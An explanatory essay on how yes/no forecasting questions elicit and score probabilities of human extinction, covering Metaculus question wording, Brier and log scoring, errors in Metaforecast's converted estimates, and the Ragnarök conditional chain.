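# Yes/No Forecasting Questions on Existential Risk: How They Elicit Probabilities and What the Numbers Mean

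## What a yes/no question about extinction asks, and how the answers are scored

A yes/no forecasting question, also called a binary question, asks whether an event will happen by a given date, and people answer with the probability they assign to Yes. Exactly one of the two answers can be correct, so a 3% probability of Yes implies a 97% probability of No. Forecasting sites, tournaments and prediction markets run such questions on elections, interest rates and ceasefires. Since at least 2018 they have also run them on existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term prospects.

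Asking for a probability may reveal that two people who both call extinction "unlikely" mean 5% and 0.01%, a difference that would lead them to set very different priorities. But yes/no forecasting questions were developed for events that resolve within months. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that standard forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Whether careful wording and scoring can make up for these problems depends on details that a headline figure of "1%" omits.

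### One question, taken apart

Volunteers on the site Metaculus enter probabilities and collect points for accuracy. One of the site's questions about extinction is "will there be zero living humans on planet earth on January 1, 2100?" *Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), an update to the data behind the forecast search engine Metaforecast, reproduces this wording.

The event is the absence of humans, and the fine print defines a human as a biological creature who descends from people of around the year 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or who could have viable offspring with them. This excludes AIs, emulated minds running on computers, and any new species that someone has engineered and raised in artificial wombs. The answer could therefore be Yes in a future that some people would welcome, in which everybody has chosen to move into another form. Read literally, the question could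 also resolve Yes while a colony thrives on Mars, although Metaculus's current title, *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, doesn't mention a planet. A forecaster could ignore these cases on most questions, but when the whole forecast is 1%, a case that contributes a tenth of a percentage point makes up a tenth of it.

The answer is Yes only if nobody survives, so a few hundred people in a bunker or one isolated tribe would make it No. Under *Will climate change wipe out humanity by 2100?*, a question on the play-money market site Manifold, a commenter argues that conflict might wipe out some remote indigenous peoples but seems very unlikely to wipe out all of them, least of all through climate change alone. Other questions set a higher threshold. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses 5,000 people, so nobody has to establish that the last survivor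 is dead.

A probability of extinction means very little without a deadline. A 1% chance between late 2026 and 2100, spread evenly, is roughly 1 in 7,000 a year, whereas the same 1% by 2030 would be an emergency. Most deadlines are calendar dates, but *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) sets its deadline five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). The 142 forecasters on that question collectively gave a probability of 2%. Comparing that 2% with a forecast for 2100 requires assumptions about when such AI will arrive and what happens after the five years.

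The zero-humans question leaves out the cause of extinction, so its writer doesn't have to define one. A question that adds "because of AI" or "because of climate change" needs a definition of "because". Good Judgment Open's *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* (2022) gives an unusually careful one. A cause must be necessary but need not be sufficient, so climate change counts if it is an indispensable part of some combination that kills everyone, even if other combinations could have done the same. Suppose failed harvests start a war, the war turns nuclear, and the winter that follows kills the survivors. Under this definition, climate change and nuclear war both caused the extinction. Probabilities for separate causes can therefore add up to more than the probability of extinction itself, because the sum counts some futures twice. A stricter word such as "principally"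 would stop the double counting but lead to arguments about which cause mattered most. Good Judgment Open never scored the question, and an administrator later voided it.

On an ordinary question, the site's staff check the sources named in the resolution criteria (the written rules for what counts as Yes) and post the answer. On the extinction question, anyone alive on January 1, 2100 can confirm No, but nobody would be left to confirm Yes. In a note to forecasters, the question's author concedes that points would be worth little after extinction and that a human population of zero would be practically impossible to verify. The author asks them to predict in good faith anyway, although the site normally scores forecasts so that it doesn't have to rely on good faith.

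### Why writers count heads

Extinction is the narrowest of the outcomes that people include under existential risk. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A *global catastrophe*, in most question sets that use the term, is the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. If 800 million people died within five years and humanity rebuilt within a century, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if hardly anyone was killed in establishing it.

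Existential catastrophe is what most people in the field care about, but it makes a poor forecasting question. To resolve it, a judge would have to decide what humanity could have achieved, decide that losing it was bad (people disagree about what a good future is), and establish that the loss is permanent, which no observation on a given date could show. A question about population size avoids these problems because demographers already estimate population and would not miss a fall of 10%.

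Question writers therefore ask about substitutes for existential catastrophe. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger describes how his team split existential catastrophe into one set of questions about extinction and another about catastrophic risk. Both sets can be resolved by counting people, but they leave out existential catastrophes that kill no one, and the catastrophic-risk questions include disasters from which humanity would recover.

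The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Tamay (2018) opened a question in Metaculus's Ragnarök series on whether the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. In August 2025 the community forecast was 35%. The forecast for extinction, on the same site and with almost the same deadline, was about 1%. Different people answered the two questions at different times, so the ratio is rough, but a newspaper could report either figure as "the risk of catastrophe this century" and give its readers very different impressions.

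### Opinions, forecasts and prices

A probability of extinction may be only a stated opinion. An informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, and respondents had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. The background text to the Metaculus question, as reproduced by NunoSempere, warns that people who attend such a conference probably already think the risk is high. The conference report also advised readers to treat the results cautiously.

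The number can also come from forecasters whom a site or tournament will later score. By early 2025, 1,285 people had entered a forecast on the Metaculus question, and the site displayed 1%, with a spread from 0.1% to 8%. Metaculus displays the median, and a different way of summarising the same forecasts can give a very different number. On the question about AI and the 5,000 threshold, 44 forecasters had a median of 1% but a mean of 19.1%, because most of them gave tiny numbers and a minority gave very large ones.

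The number can also be a market price. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes an ordinary question about whether US measles cases will reach 2,000 in 2025. Suppose a market sells YES shares that pay $1 if they do and NO shares that pay $1 if they don't, and YES trades at 20 cents. Anna thinks the chance is 30%, so she buys 100 YES shares for $20 and expects to get back $30 on average. Her orders use up the cheapest offers, which raises the price, and she has no reason to keep buying once it reaches 30 cents. Ben thinks the chance is 10%, so he values a NO share at 90 cents and buys at 80. His purchases push the YES price back down. The price settles where the money behind the two views balances.

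The YES and NO prices also can't drift far from a total of $1. If YES cost 20 cents and NO cost 75, anyone could buy one of each for 95 cents and collect a dollar however the measles question resolved. Traders who know more tend to make money, which gives them more to trade with later. These are the usual reasons for reading a YES price of 20 cents as a probability of about 20%. That reading works well enough where fees are small, many people trade, and the payout comes before lost interest cancels the profit. It also requires that winners on either side can collect, and nobody could collect on a YES share in human extinction.

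### The Brier and log scores

A site that wants honest probabilities needs a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Subtracting points equal to the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, does not do this. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 1% and says so expects to lose 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198 points, but would expect to lose only 0.01 by saying 0%. Everyone who believes the probability is below one half does best by reporting zero, so readers could not tell a belief of 1% from a belief of 10%.

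The *Brier score* repairs this by squaring the gap. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome; the score is (*p* − *y*)², and lower is better. Now let *q* be the probability that the forecaster really believes. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)²; otherwise it is *p*². The expected score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

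The second term on the right does not depend on *p*, so the forecaster cannot change it. The first is never negative and is zero only when *p* = *q*, so forecasters get the best expected score only by stating their true belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. Reporting *p* instead of *q* worsens the expected score by exactly (*p* − *q*)².

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: ln *p* after a Yes, ln(1 − *p*) after a No. It is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, so this rule is proper too. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong gets a Brier score of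 1 but a log score of minus infinity.

### Telling one in a hundred from one in a thousand

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has the best expected score, but properness doesn't determine how much better it is. The table compares three forecasters, one of whom is right, when the true probability of extinction by some date is 0.1%. The last two columns show how much worse a wrong report scores on average. For the log score, this difference is measured in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms.

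| Stated probability | Brier if No | Brier if Yes | Log if No | Log if Yes | Expected Brier cost | Expected log cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.91 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | −0.010 | −4.61 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | −0.105 | −2.30 | 0.0098 | 0.0997 |

If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% overstates the danger tenfold but worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.000081. A tenfold error matters a great deal when deciding how much to spend on prevention, but the Brier penalty depends on the gap in percentage points. Here the gap is 0.9 points, so the expected penalty is the same as for saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. A forecaster with a spare hour would therefore improve their score more by working on almost any other question.

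The log score does better. Its average penalty for the tenfold error is 0.0067 nats, about 40 times its penalty for the 50.9% forecast. But that is still small compared with the effect of chance, since a single surprising Yes would leave the better forecaster's score 2.3 nats worse than the other's.

Telling these two forecasters apart would take roughly 445 resolved questions if the questions were independent, each had a true probability of 0.1%, and one forecaster always said 0.1% while the other always said 1%. The expected gap in log score, 0.0067 nats per question, is also the average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of the better forecaster. Reaching odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for a convincing result, requires ln 20, or about 3 nats, and 3 divided by 0.0067 gives the figure of roughly 445. A conventional significance test gives a similar number. If no more than one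 of 475 questions resolved Yes, an observer could reject the 1% forecaster at the 5% level, and a true probability of 0.1% gives a 92% chance of such a record.

In itself, 445 questions is not an unreasonable number. By the same calculation, telling a 70% forecaster from a 60% forecaster when the true probability is 70% takes about 140. Bosse and colleagues point out that all forecasting needs this much data, because each question yields one outcome and never shows the probability behind it. Extinction, however, can't supply enough questions. There is only one humanity, so the question about 2100 will resolve once. Asking a new question every year would take more than four centuries, and an extinction would end the series. Lower probabilities require proportionally more questions, with about 4,500 needed to separate 0.01% from 0.1%.

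A single No is hardly any evidence of which forecast was right. The lower probability always scores better on a No, even if the higher one was more accurate, and a forecast of 0% scores best of all. So if humans are still around in 2100, the most optimistic forecasters will have the best scores, even if the risk was 10% and humanity was lucky.

Karger and colleagues list this among the ten problems that a tournament on existential risk must solve. They want scoring rules that reward fine distinctions "deep in tail-risk territory", answer formats that let people express those distinctions, and training in simulated worlds where participants can practise on probabilities below 1%. To deal with the missing outcomes, they mainly propose reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group.

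### What machine forecasters add

Some of the newest evidence on scoring rules comes from language models, which are convenient to study because a researcher can train the same model several times and change only the rule. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it 7,076 yes/no questions drawn from news events, along with articles published before a cutoff date. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training made it more likely to reason in the ways that had scored above the average of the eight. They then tested each version on 965 questions it had not seen.

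They compared five proper scoring rules. Training with each rule improved on the untrained model, whose Brier score on the test questions was 0.186. Training on the Brier score lowered this to 0.1648 and training on the log score to 0.1653, a negligible difference. They repeated the training three times with each of these two rules and confirmed that gaps of this size depend on the run. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, differed more. The average mismatch was 4.3 percentage points after log training, 5.7 after Brier training, and 9.5 after training with a rule that concentrates its penalties around 50%, only slightly better than the untrained model's 11.0.

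The models also made different kinds of errors. Turtel and colleagues split the errors statistically into bias (forecasts too high or too low across the board), information (how far the forecasts track what happens) and noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). The Brier-trained model gained most on information, and the log-trained model had the least noise. This difference held up in the repeated runs. The comparison among all five rules rests on one run each, of one model on one set of questions, so the full ranking is less reliable than the basic finding that rules that equally reward honest forecasts in theory can produce different forecasters when training is finite.

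One of the five looks as if it might help with extinction. Any rule in the family that Turtel and colleagues draw on amounts to a choice of weights along the scale from 0 to 1, and the price of saying *p* when the truth is *q* is

$$\int_q^p (c-q)\,w(c)\,dc,$$

where *w*(*c*) is the weight at probability *c*. The Brier score corresponds to equal weights everywhere, which is why it prices a gap of 0.9 points the same at the bottom of the scale as in the middle. The rule called Beta(2,8) shifts weight towards low probabilities. But "low" here means around 12.5%, where its weight peaks; below about 1.5% the weight drops under that of the equal-weight rule, and at zero it vanishes. For the forecasters at 0.1% and 1% it would charge about half as much as the equal-weight rule does. The log score's weight, 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), keeps growing all the way down, so among these five it is the natural choice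 for tail risks.

The experiment could not test that, because its questions did not cover very rare events. About 28% of them resolved Yes, all within 90 days. To keep the arithmetic stable, Turtel and colleagues also clipped every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, so a forecast of 0.001% received the same reward as one of 0.1%. This is sensible for questions about tariffs, but many people put the probability of extinction below 0.1%, and training of this kind never rewards a model for distinguishing among probabilities that low. The model's answer to an extinction question therefore deserves suspicion.

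Scoring needs hundreds of resolved questions, and the second line of work also automates writing them. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch gave 2,500 news articles and company analyses to AI agents with web access. The agents drafted 14,073 questions with resolution criteria. Other agents rated the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether another agent could find the answer, and only drafts with top marks on every criterion passed. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

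A human expert then worked through 100 of the questions by hand and judged that 3 had no valid answer and should be annulled. The company estimates a failure rate of about 4% and compares it favourably with Metaculus's historical rate of about 8%. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the 95% interval for 3 failures in 100 runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, which includes the Metaculus figure, and the company was testing its own product. Outside forecasters who read 149 of the questions rejected 12 of them, or 8%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. It is fair to say that the questions are about as good as Metaculus's, which is still remarkable given how little human labour they took.

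All three failures came from a missing source. A government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of data, and in the other two cases the body named in the criteria did not publish the figure. Bosse and colleagues also found that No is often the harder answer to establish. An American attack on Greenland would make the news, so a lack of reports is enough to show that it has not happened. But a lack of reports doesn't settle whether the US Treasury added five Venezuelan names to a sanctions list, and their automated resolver got that question wrong. Extinction questions have the opposite difficulty, because No is very easy to establish and no source would exist to confirm a Yes.

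Their criteria for a good question include resolution within a reasonable time and a probability not near 0% or 100%, because the outcome otherwise reveals little about anyone's skill. They originally planned to discard as trivial any question with a quick forecast below 2% or above 98%, and kept such questions only because there were so few. The Metaculus question on human extinction, at 1%, would have fallen below the 2% cutoff.

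## Published estimates rewritten as yes/no records in Metaforecast

Most of the extinction probabilities in circulation first appeared in places such as philosophers' books, interviews with researchers and forum comments, rather than as answers to forecasting questions. In 2020 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, gathered all the estimates he could find into a public spreadsheet. In March 2021, the search engine Metaforecast held about 90 of them as yes/no records. Comparing these records with the original estimates shows how the yes/no format affects numbers that were not produced for it.

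### From literature review to search engine

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge traces the work of collecting such estimates back to SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, who compiled a list between 2017 and 2020 for a paper on the field's methods. They presented each estimate with its method and evidence, and assessed how well these suited their purpose. Aird combined their list with estimates from less formal sources, such as podcasts and forum posts.

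He had noticed that people kept returning to the 2008 Oxford conference poll, often because they had never seen another figure, and he believed the poll had influenced his own choice of career. He expected people to rely on the estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, in the same way for another dozen years. He hoped that a wide spread of estimates would make any one of them less influential.

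Aird converted every estimate into a percentage and kept the original expression in brackets. On the front sheet, he warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, and that it is often hard to tell exactly what they were estimating. Most entries within a category are about different things. They may cover different periods, or one may be about extinction and another about existential catastrophe in general.

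Metaforecast launched on 7 March 2021 to let people search forecasts from many sites together. In *Introducing Metaforecast*, Sempere (2021) complained that forecasting sites worded similar questions differently and published the answers in different forms, which made them hard to find. The new site fetched about 2,100 active questions every day from more than ten platforms. The launch list contained no extinction estimates, but Sempere suggested that the site might one day search books and Twitter for probabilistic claims. Nine days after the launch, its data included Aird's collection as a "platform" called "X-risk estimates".

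### One record

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6. This is how Metaforecast stored his estimate:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Total existential risk by 2120 |
| Author | Toby Ord (~2020) |
| Platform | X-risk estimates |
| Link | Aird's spreadsheet |
| Description | "Actual estimate: ~17% (~1 in 6)", followed by notes |
| Options | Yes: 0.17; No: 0.83 |
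| Number of forecasts | blank |
| Number of forecasters | blank |
| Stars | 2 |

The author line comes from *Daily commit* (Sempere, 2021), a saved change to Metaforecast's data that credits each estimate to a person or survey and gives a rough year.

Ord gave only the 1 in 6 estimate. Metaforecast stored each question as a list of named options with probabilities, so it also needed a No, which it calculated by subtracting the Yes from one. In another record, Ord thought the risk would be "about one in three" if humanity carried on as it was, and the stored No is 0.6699999999999999 because of a rounding error in the computer's subtraction. Ord had asked readers to treat his figures only as a guide to the order of magnitude. The 1 in 6 record repeats this request in its description, but not in the options, which hold only names and probabilities.

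The two blank fields, which on Metaculus would hold the number of forecasts and the number of forecasters, matter more than the rounding. Nobody forecast or traded on the X-risk records. The records have no resolution criteria, and some have no deadline. One, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is titled only "Existential disaster will do us in". Ord won't be scored on his 17%, and it was never a market price.

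Visitors could learn little of this from Metaforecast's star ratings, which grade quality from one to five. Every X-risk record had two stars, the same rating Sempere gave to PredictIt, a real-money betting market, and to Metaculus questions with fewer than 100 forecasts. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which hosted Metaforecast, acknowledges on the site's About page that the stars have "a strong subjective component". A subjective rating could still have distinguished Ord's book from a forum comment, but both received two stars.

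### What the conversion did

Each record holds only one probability of Yes, so Metaforecast had to replace ranges with single numbers, generally the midpoint. For example, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave a 0–10% probability of AI ending human life or causing a collapse without recovery, which Metaforecast recorded as 5%.

The midpoint represents a narrow range fairly well, but it can badly misrepresent a wide one. When a range spans several orders of magnitude, its arithmetic midpoint is about half the upper end, almost regardless of the lower end. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put the annual probability of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic between 0.0000016% and 0.008%, a 5,000-fold range. The stored figure, 0.004%, is half the upper end and 2,500 times the lower end. The geometric mean, which is the same multiple away from each end, would be about 0.0001%, roughly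 35 times lower than the stored figure.

Midpoints also created some false agreement. Five of the AI records have a Yes probability of 5%. Two are medians from the Oxford conference, one for extinction by 2100 through superintelligent AI and one for at least a billion deaths from it. The third comes from a 2017 survey of AI researchers, who gave 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with no date. The fourth is Aird's reading of remarks by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, which Aird warned might not have been meant literally. The fifth is Pamlin and Armstrong's midpoint. In a list of search results, these look like four independent sources that reached the same answer, but Pamlin and Armstrong gave only a range of 0–10%.

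Metaforecast recorded some bounds as exact probabilities. The philosopher John Leslie had called humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". Aird turned this into a risk of extinction "at or above 30%", and Metaforecast stored 30%. Bostrom's "at or above 25%" likewise became 25%. Both records understate the danger that Leslie and Bostrom had in mind. But Ozzie Gooen, who helped to build Metaforecast, had written in a forum comment that sentient life had a better than 20% chance of lasting for billions of years, and storing that as 20% understates the chance of survival. Because these errors run in opposite directions, no single adjustment to the whole set would correct them.

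The Metaculus entry is a copy of real forecasts from the live question on whether any humans will be alive in 2100. The record gives the forecasters' mean, 8%, while Metaculus displays their median, 1%. The Oxford conference's 19% is also a median, so comparing it with the recorded 8% makes the gap between the two groups look much smaller than the gap between their medians, 19% and 1%.

In some records, Yes means survival. Leslie's statement about survival became a statement about extinction, but the astronomer Martin Rees's record is still about survival. It is titled "Our present civilization on earth will survive to the end of the present century", and his "no better than fifty-fifty" became a Yes of 50%. Ord also has a record at 50%, for humanity avoiding every existential catastrophe and going on to fulfil its potential. A program that treated every record as a risk and ranked them by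 Yes probability would therefore place this good outcome well above Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe.

The record for the astrophysicist Richard Gott's estimate is unusual because its 5% probability of Yes combines two opposite outcomes, humanity disappearing within 5,100 years and humanity lasting more than 7.8 million years. Gott assumes that we are not living at a special moment in humanity's lifespan, and he assigns half of the 5% to each outcome. His probability that humanity will disappear within 5,100 years is therefore 2.5%, but the record doesn't include that number.

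Other entries were not about events. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the risk of failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%. That reduction could come from a 10% chance of losing everything, a 20% chance of losing half, or the certainty of losing a tenth. The probability of a total loss is 10% only in the first case. Metaforecast stored the estimate with Yes and No as its options, but it is hard to say what Yes would mean. It also stored "Climate change will cause more suffering than it prevents" at 50%, although no observation could ever settle that claim.

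Conditional and unconditional estimates are in the same field of the records. The set includes two of Ord's estimates about nuclear war. He put the probability of a full-scale war within a hundred years at 5%, and the probability that it would end humanity's potential, if it happened, at 2%. His estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is the product of the two, 0.1%, so a reader who mistakes the 2% for that estimate overstates the risk he gave by a factor of twenty.

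### Three slips in the arithmetic

Some of the numbers were wrong. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century between 33% and 50%. The file recorded the midpoint as 41.5, or 4,150%, instead of 0.415. The probability of No, calculated by subtracting that number from one, was therefore −40.5. Sempere corrected the pair to 0.415 and 0.585 on 16 March 2021.

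Two less obvious errors remained after that correction. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had given 0.1–1% for an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century. The midpoint is 0.55%, but the record lists 5.5%. Christiano's 10% was recorded as 1%. Garfinkel's recorded estimate is therefore 5.5 times Christiano's, although Christiano's original estimate was 10 to 100 times Garfinkel's. No later correction of either error has been found.

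Tallinn's record was easy to spot because a probability can't be negative. But 5.5% and 1% are plausible probabilities, so no automatic check on the options would reject them, and a reader would have to compare each one with the "Actual estimate" line in the description. That line could be wrong too. In the commit that repaired Tallinn's entry, NunoSempere updated the description of the Metaculus question to a mean of 7% but left the stored Yes at 8%.

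The tenfold error affects an estimate that Christiano himself considered rough. In the interview that produced it, he said, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number," and added that he would give entirely different numbers if asked again.

### A year, a century, five centuries

Even if every figure in the set were correct, the Yes column would still mix probabilities for very different periods. Willard Wells's estimate of extinction risk, 0.35% (the midpoint of 0.3–0.4%), is for a single year, while Leslie's estimate of 30% is for 500 years, so the higher figure doesn't show that Leslie was more pessimistic.

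To compare them, suppose that the risk in each year is the same, *r*, for anyone who has survived until then. The chance of surviving *n* years in a row is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of extinction at some point within them is

$$P_n = 1-(1-r)^n.$$

For Wells, *r* is 0.0035, so over a century the risk is 1 − 0.9965¹⁰⁰, or about 29.6%. Multiplying 0.35% by 100 would give 35%, which is too high because humanity can go extinct only once. Solving the formula for *r* converts a risk over a long period into an annual rate, as the table shows for four records.

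| Record | Stored Yes | Period | Per year | Per century | Per five centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells | 0.35% | 1 year | 0.35% | 29.6% | 83% |
| Oxford conference | 19% | 92 years (2008–2100) | 0.23% | 20.5% | 68% |
| Ord | 17% | 100 years | 0.19% | 17% | 61% |
| Leslie | 30% | 500 years | 0.07% | 6.9% | 30% |

By the stored figures Leslie is the most alarmed of the four and Wells the least. Over any common period it is the other way round. (Ord's figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction, so on extinction alone he would come out lower.)

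The conversion assumes constant risk, which at least one of the estimators plainly rejects. If humanity faced a 17% risk in every century, its chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16%, and its chance of surviving indefinitely would be zero. Yet Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Dividing that 50% by the 83% chance of getting through the first century implies that a humanity that reaches 2120 has at least a 60% chance of never suffering one. He believes the danger is concentrated in the present period, so he would not endorse the 61% in the last column of his row. Wells's title refers to the annual probability "as of 2009", which doesn't justify projecting it across a century either. The converted figures help show that the raw column is misleading, but they are poor evidence of what these people believed about any period other than the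 one they estimated.

### What the set was good for

The case for converting the estimates is that people could then find them by searching. QURI's About page lists "X-risk" as one of six suggested searches. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader recommends a tool for searching Metaforecast from within Elicit, a research assistant, and links to its first 120 results for "existential risk". Search results also show opinions beside live forecasts. This is somewhat useful for very small probabilities, because prediction markets rarely go below 5%, according to QURI, while several of the X-risk records are below 0.001%.

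The entries are also comparable where they share a source. The Oxford conference asked the same people about several causes and three levels of severity, all with the deadline of 2100. Its medians survive the move into yes/no records almost intact:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
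| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents thought a natural pandemic and a superintelligent AI equally likely to kill a billion people. Compared with those estimates, their median probability of extinction was a hundred times lower for the pandemic but the same for the AI, presumably because they expected some people to survive a disease but not a hostile AI. Someone who saw only the headline 19% would miss this difference. Even here, the period covered is slightly uncertain, because Beard and his co-authors state in their appendix that the extinction questions for separate causes had no time frame. Aird thought that statement was mistaken but wasn't certain.

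Comparing the records across sources mostly doesn't work, especially for anyone who uses only the numbers. Sempere offered the data as a file that other programs could read. A person who opened a record would find the original estimate in the description and could undo most of the conversions described above. A program that averaged the Yes column would count Stuart Armstrong twice (at 40% for an interview in 2014 and 17.5% for one in 2020), treat Rees's hope of survival as a risk, and mix annual rates with risks over centuries. CSER advises against combining such estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact, and against repeating them as facts.

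The set also did little to reduce the influence of the two sources that had worried Aird. Of the roughly 90 records in the March 2021 file, 22 come from the Oxford conference and 11 from Ord, together more than a third of the total.

The set would have been more defensible if Metaforecast had stored the time horizon, the outcome, and the upper and lower bounds in separate fields, and left the probability blank where the author had not given one. The yes/no format suits questions that will eventually have an answer and that someone has tried to forecast, but it mainly makes a collection of remarks look more precise than it is.

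Neither collection is current. Aird last updated his spreadsheet on 1 May 2023, and he offers to replace it with a link if someone makes a better version modeled on his later nuclear risk database. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, written in about 2026, QURI's founder reports that Metaforecast has not worked for some time and that QURI will formally close it unless someone offers to revive it. Metaforecast's About page still lists QURI as its maintainer.

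## Metaculus: one extinction question and a chain of conditional ones

Metaculus's questions on extinction avoid the main faults of Metaforecast's borrowed records, because they have deadlines and written resolution criteria, and people chose to answer them. One question, which a user called jzima opened on 12 November 2017, asks directly about extinction before 2100. The Ragnarök series instead uses a chain of conditional questions that leads from a disaster of any kind to the deaths of nearly everyone. The two approaches should give compatible answers, but in July 2025 a reader found that they differed by a factor of 12 to 40.

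### How the chain works

Tamay Besiroglu started Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* in October 2018. His first question is whether a global catastrophe, defined as a 10% fall in population, will occur before 2100. Further questions assume that it does and are about its cause. One is whether it will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode"; others cover nuclear war, bioengineering, nanotechnology, climate change or geoengineering, natural pandemics and "other risks". The remaining questions assume a catastrophe with a particular cause and concern whether it will also cause near-extinction, defined as a fall in population of at least 95% within 25 years.

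A question that assumes another event is a conditional question, and its answer can be multiplied by the probability of the event it assumes. Write *C* for a global catastrophe by 2100 and *N* for near-extinction, and read the vertical bar as "given". For AI the chain is

$$P(N \text{ from AI}) = P(C)\times P(\text{AI is the cause}\mid C)\times P(N\mid \text{AI catastrophe}).$$

In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance of a catastrophe on Tamay's opening question. They gave a 28% chance that AI would be the cause if one occurred, and a 22% chance of near-extinction if AI caused it. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 350 contain a catastrophe, AI causes it in 98 of those, and about 22 of the 98 end in near-extinction, so the forecasts imply about a 2.2% chance of near-extinction from an AI catastrophe.

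| Date of the readings | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI as the cause | 95% loss, given an AI catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 35% | 30% | 45–65% | 4.7–6.8% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% | 2.2% |
| Autumn 2025 | 33% | 27% | 30% | 2.7% |

The top row has a range because answers about the size of an AI catastrophe were falling quickly, from 65% in September 2024 to 45% later that year. The 30% in the bottom row, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), comes from 309 forecasters and is the latest reading found. A newer reading for AI as the cause, from 21 June 2026, is 25%, with 468 forecasters. Combining it with the other two figures from autumn 2025 gives 2.5%.

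To get the probability of near-extinction from any cause, one calculates the probability of each branch and adds them up. Tamay did this in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, about three years into the series, and got an 18% chance of a catastrophe and a 3.67% chance of near-extinction, with AI accounting for 70% of the latter. He used the *Metaculus prediction*, an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with strong track records and moves towards 0% or 100% when many of them agree. The percentages in the table are *community predictions*, medians that give veterans and newcomers equal weight. In 2021, users could see the Metaculus prediction on an open question only after reaching a certain level on the site and spending its internal currency.

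### The figures that did not fit

Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, wanted to defer to forecasters on existential risk as he does on elections. On 13 July 2025, he found that the extinction question stood at 0.3%. He reported that the community predictions implied a 12.16% chance of a population decline of more than 95%, while the Metaculus predictions implied 3.66%. He concluded that the forecasts seemed to contradict each other and that he trusted his own estimates more.

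The two larger numbers were probably older than the 0.3%. The 3.66% equals the sum of the near-extinction column in Tamay's update of 24 September 2023, in *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, where AI contributes 3.39 points. The 12.16% is harder to trace. It exactly matches the chance of at least one catastrophe calculated from the same update's catastrophe column, if the causes are independent. It may therefore be the probability of losing a tenth of humanity, mislabelled as the probability of losing nearly all of it. Dickens may also have interpreted it correctly, since the community medians of late 2024 put the AI branch alone at 5–7% and the other causes would add a few points. Either way, the gap on readings from summer 2025 was smaller than the one he reported.

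### Killing 95% and killing everyone

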